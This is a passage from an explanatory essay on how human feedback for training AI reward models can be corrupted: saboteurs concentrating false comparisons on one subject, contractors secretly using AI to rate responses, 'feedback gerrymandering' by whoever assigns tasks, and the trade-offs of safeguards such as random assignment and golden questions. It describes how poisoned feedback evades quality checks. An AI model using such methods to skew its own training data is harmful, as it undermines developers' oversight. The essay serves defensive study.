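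A small group of saboteurs probably has little effect on the reward if the developer spreads each annotator's work evenly across subjects. Suppose saboteurs supply 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons. If the developer assigns cases at random, about 1% of the comparisons on any subject will be false. But if annotators choose their own subjects, the saboteurs can all pick one that makes up only 0.5% of everyone else's work. That subject will then have about 500 honest comparisons and 1,000 false ones, so two thirds of its data will be false. Some researchers have designed learners that tolerate a small share of corrupted feedback, but saboteurs who supply a small share of all feedback can still supply most of the feedback on one subject.

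### Contractors who use AI to do the work

Most cheating by paid annotators is probably less ambitious. Cox reported in September 2026 that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work, which included rating and critiquing ChatGPT's responses. One contractor said that people were caught "all the time". Another, who had lost the job, said they felt no joy in the work and needed "a little boost". Mercor, one of the companies, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches. Cox doesn't give a rate, and some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, so it's unclear how common this is.

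If annotators copy an AI's answers, the reward model learns that AI's preferences, including its mistakes. Copied answers also agree with one another, so a developer who checks quality by measuring agreement could mistake them for careful work.

Open-ended tasks seem harder to check than fixed comparisons. A developer can hide comparisons with known answers among the ordinary ones, but a written critique has no answer key. According to Cox, reviewers instead look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection tools because "they are not reliable", and not to tell contractors how they were caught.

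Researchers have a similar difficulty. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, most often because of their style or the speed of the work. More may have received such answers without noticing, since earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that 30% to 40% of workers use AI for written tasks. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

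Written answers at least contain clues about whether a machine produced them, but a click on A or B looks the same whether a person or a machine chose it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI-text detectors are therefore unsuited to multiple-choice labels. Hidden test questions may not help much either. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using questions with near-certain answers, and finds candidates by looking for comparisons where a reward model is confident. A language model would probably get most of these right, so they should catch people who click at random but not people who copy a model's answers.

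Zhang and colleagues propose a test for whether annotators are copying an AI. The developer has an AI answer the same questions, then checks whether annotators agree with one another more than the AI's answers alone would predict. Suppose that, among the questions where the AI prefers A, careful annotators choose A 90% of the time on half and 30% of the time on the other half. Two careful annotators will then agree on 70% of the questions they share, but their answers to two different questions will match only 52% of the time. Someone who copies the AI always answers A on these questions, so their answers will match a careful annotator's 60% of the time whether or not the questions are the same.

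This test was the most robust of those the researchers compared in simulations that added cheaters to real data. It works best on people who simply copy some or all of their answers, and may miss those who mix AI answers with their own judgments in more complicated ways. It could also give a low score to a careful person with unusual views.

No study here compares how often people cheat on fixed comparisons and on written answers. Fixed comparisons are easier to mark, while written answers give more evidence of who produced them. Feedback from ordinary users is harder to check than either, because developers can't realistically impose contracts or test questions on anonymous users (*Users as Annotators*, 2025).

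### Steering with honest judgments

A developer who responds to these problems by choosing the cases and leaving annotators only the judgments can still steer the reward, even if every annotator is honest.

Suppose Alice would call 60% of a chatbot's health answers unsafe but only 20% of its political ones, and Bob would do the reverse. Each has time to judge one answer. If Alice judges a political answer and Bob judges a health answer, each answer has a 20% chance of being called unsafe. If they swap, the chance is 60%. Both do the same amount of work and tell the truth in either case.

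*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tested this idea on existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items. The researchers used people's past judgments to predict how each person would judge new items, then assigned people to items to push the results in a chosen direction. Everyone kept the same workload, and every item kept the same number of judges. In the chatbot data, the demographic make-up of each item's judges also stayed the same. The researchers then trained a model on the average judgment of each item and tested it on items it hadn't seen.

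In one split of the chatbot-safety data, 104 people each judged three responses. The model trained under a neutral assignment flagged 15.6% of new responses as unsafe, and the one trained under the steered assignment flagged 72.4%. In a second split, the share rose only from 0% to 5.0%. Two designs based on a larger dataset showed increases of 8.9 and 6.1 percentage points over the average of six neutral assignments, though the 6.1-point increase could have been due to chance. When the researchers compared the design behind that smaller increase with two other neutral assignments, the share fell by an estimated 5.5 points. The first split therefore shows how bad the problem can get but is a poor guide to its usual size.

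The results for videos were more consistent. Forty-eight people had rated how hazardous road scenes looked, and the researchers used 18 training ratings from each. Steering upwards raised the model's ratings of new videos by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.5. The share of videos rated highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering.

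The person assigning the tasks benefits from knowing which subjects each annotator is harsh about. Knowing that an annotator is generally harsh doesn't help, because a harsh annotator with a fixed workload is equally harsh on whatever they are assigned. When Liu and colleagues kept each person's record but shuffled which videos it referred to, the gap between the upward and downward models disappeared. With the records intact, the gap was 2.3 points when they linked 16 past ratings to each person and 7.0 points when they linked 288.

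The researchers removed more than half of this gap by fixing half of the assignments in advance, without looking at anyone's judgments, and letting the person steering choose the rest. The gap fell from 7.0 points to 2.8 with one type of model and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another, and the developer still got the same number of ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set mix of content also narrowed the gap for videos, but it didn't clearly help with chatbot responses.

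These simulations don't show that any company steers its data this way. They do show that taking the choice of cases away from annotators only moves that power to whoever assigns the tasks. Annotators who choose their own cases can bias the data too, but they would have to coordinate to push it in a chosen direction, while one person with a scheduling tool can do it alone. Task assignment can also bias the data by accident, for instance if a developer sends health questions to people who have shown an interest in health and who turn out to be unusually strict about it. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly write that the weights designers give to different people "concentrate power in whoever sets them". In ordinary RLHF, choosing who labels already sets such weights.

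### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard gives up some of the information that made control useful in the first place.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Steering through who judges what | Some matching of cases to expertise |
| Hidden test questions | Careless or random answers | Time that could go to questions with unknown answers |
| Removing suspect annotators | Copying, carelessness and sabotage | Honest people with unusual views |
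| Medians and votes | Exaggeration | Strength of feeling and rare knowledge |

Random assignment seems to offer the best tradeoff between preventing manipulation and matching annotators to suitable tasks. Scientific conferences have a similar problem when reviewers try to get assigned to a friend's paper or a rival's. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that a conference could cap the chance of any reviewer getting any particular paper at 50% and still keep 90.8% of the best possible match between reviewers and papers. An annotation project could likewise assign medical questions at random among qualified doctors. This wouldn't stop a developer from choosing which doctors to hire, so an outside auditor would still need to see how the developer recruited people and assigned the work. Liu, Guo and Conitzer recommend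 that audits record the assignment rules, what the person assigning the tasks knew, and how much each person contributed.

Checking annotators with test questions is harder than it first appears. In their study of golden questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred. If annotators always made the same effort, the uncertainty about whether a given annotator would pass would shrink exponentially as the developer added questions. But annotators who are paid for passing can reduce their effort until they only just pass. The uncertainty then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little under 60%. The questions also have to be clear-cut, so they show little about how someone handles a difficult case. Removing people who do badly on a check can also change the majority verdicts, as Ghafouri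 and colleagues found with inconsistent annotators.

A median can discard the most valuable judgment. Suppose two annotators give a legal answer 8 out of 10, and a lawyer gives it 1 because it cites an invented ruling. The median is 8, the same as if the lawyer had agreed with the others. The average is 5.7, but it would also be 5.7 if the 1 came from an annotator who simply disliked the answer. A developer could keep all the ratings and use the gap between the average and the median to decide which cases to investigate. The lawyer could then point to the invented ruling, while someone who had exaggerated would have to find a reason that another person could check.
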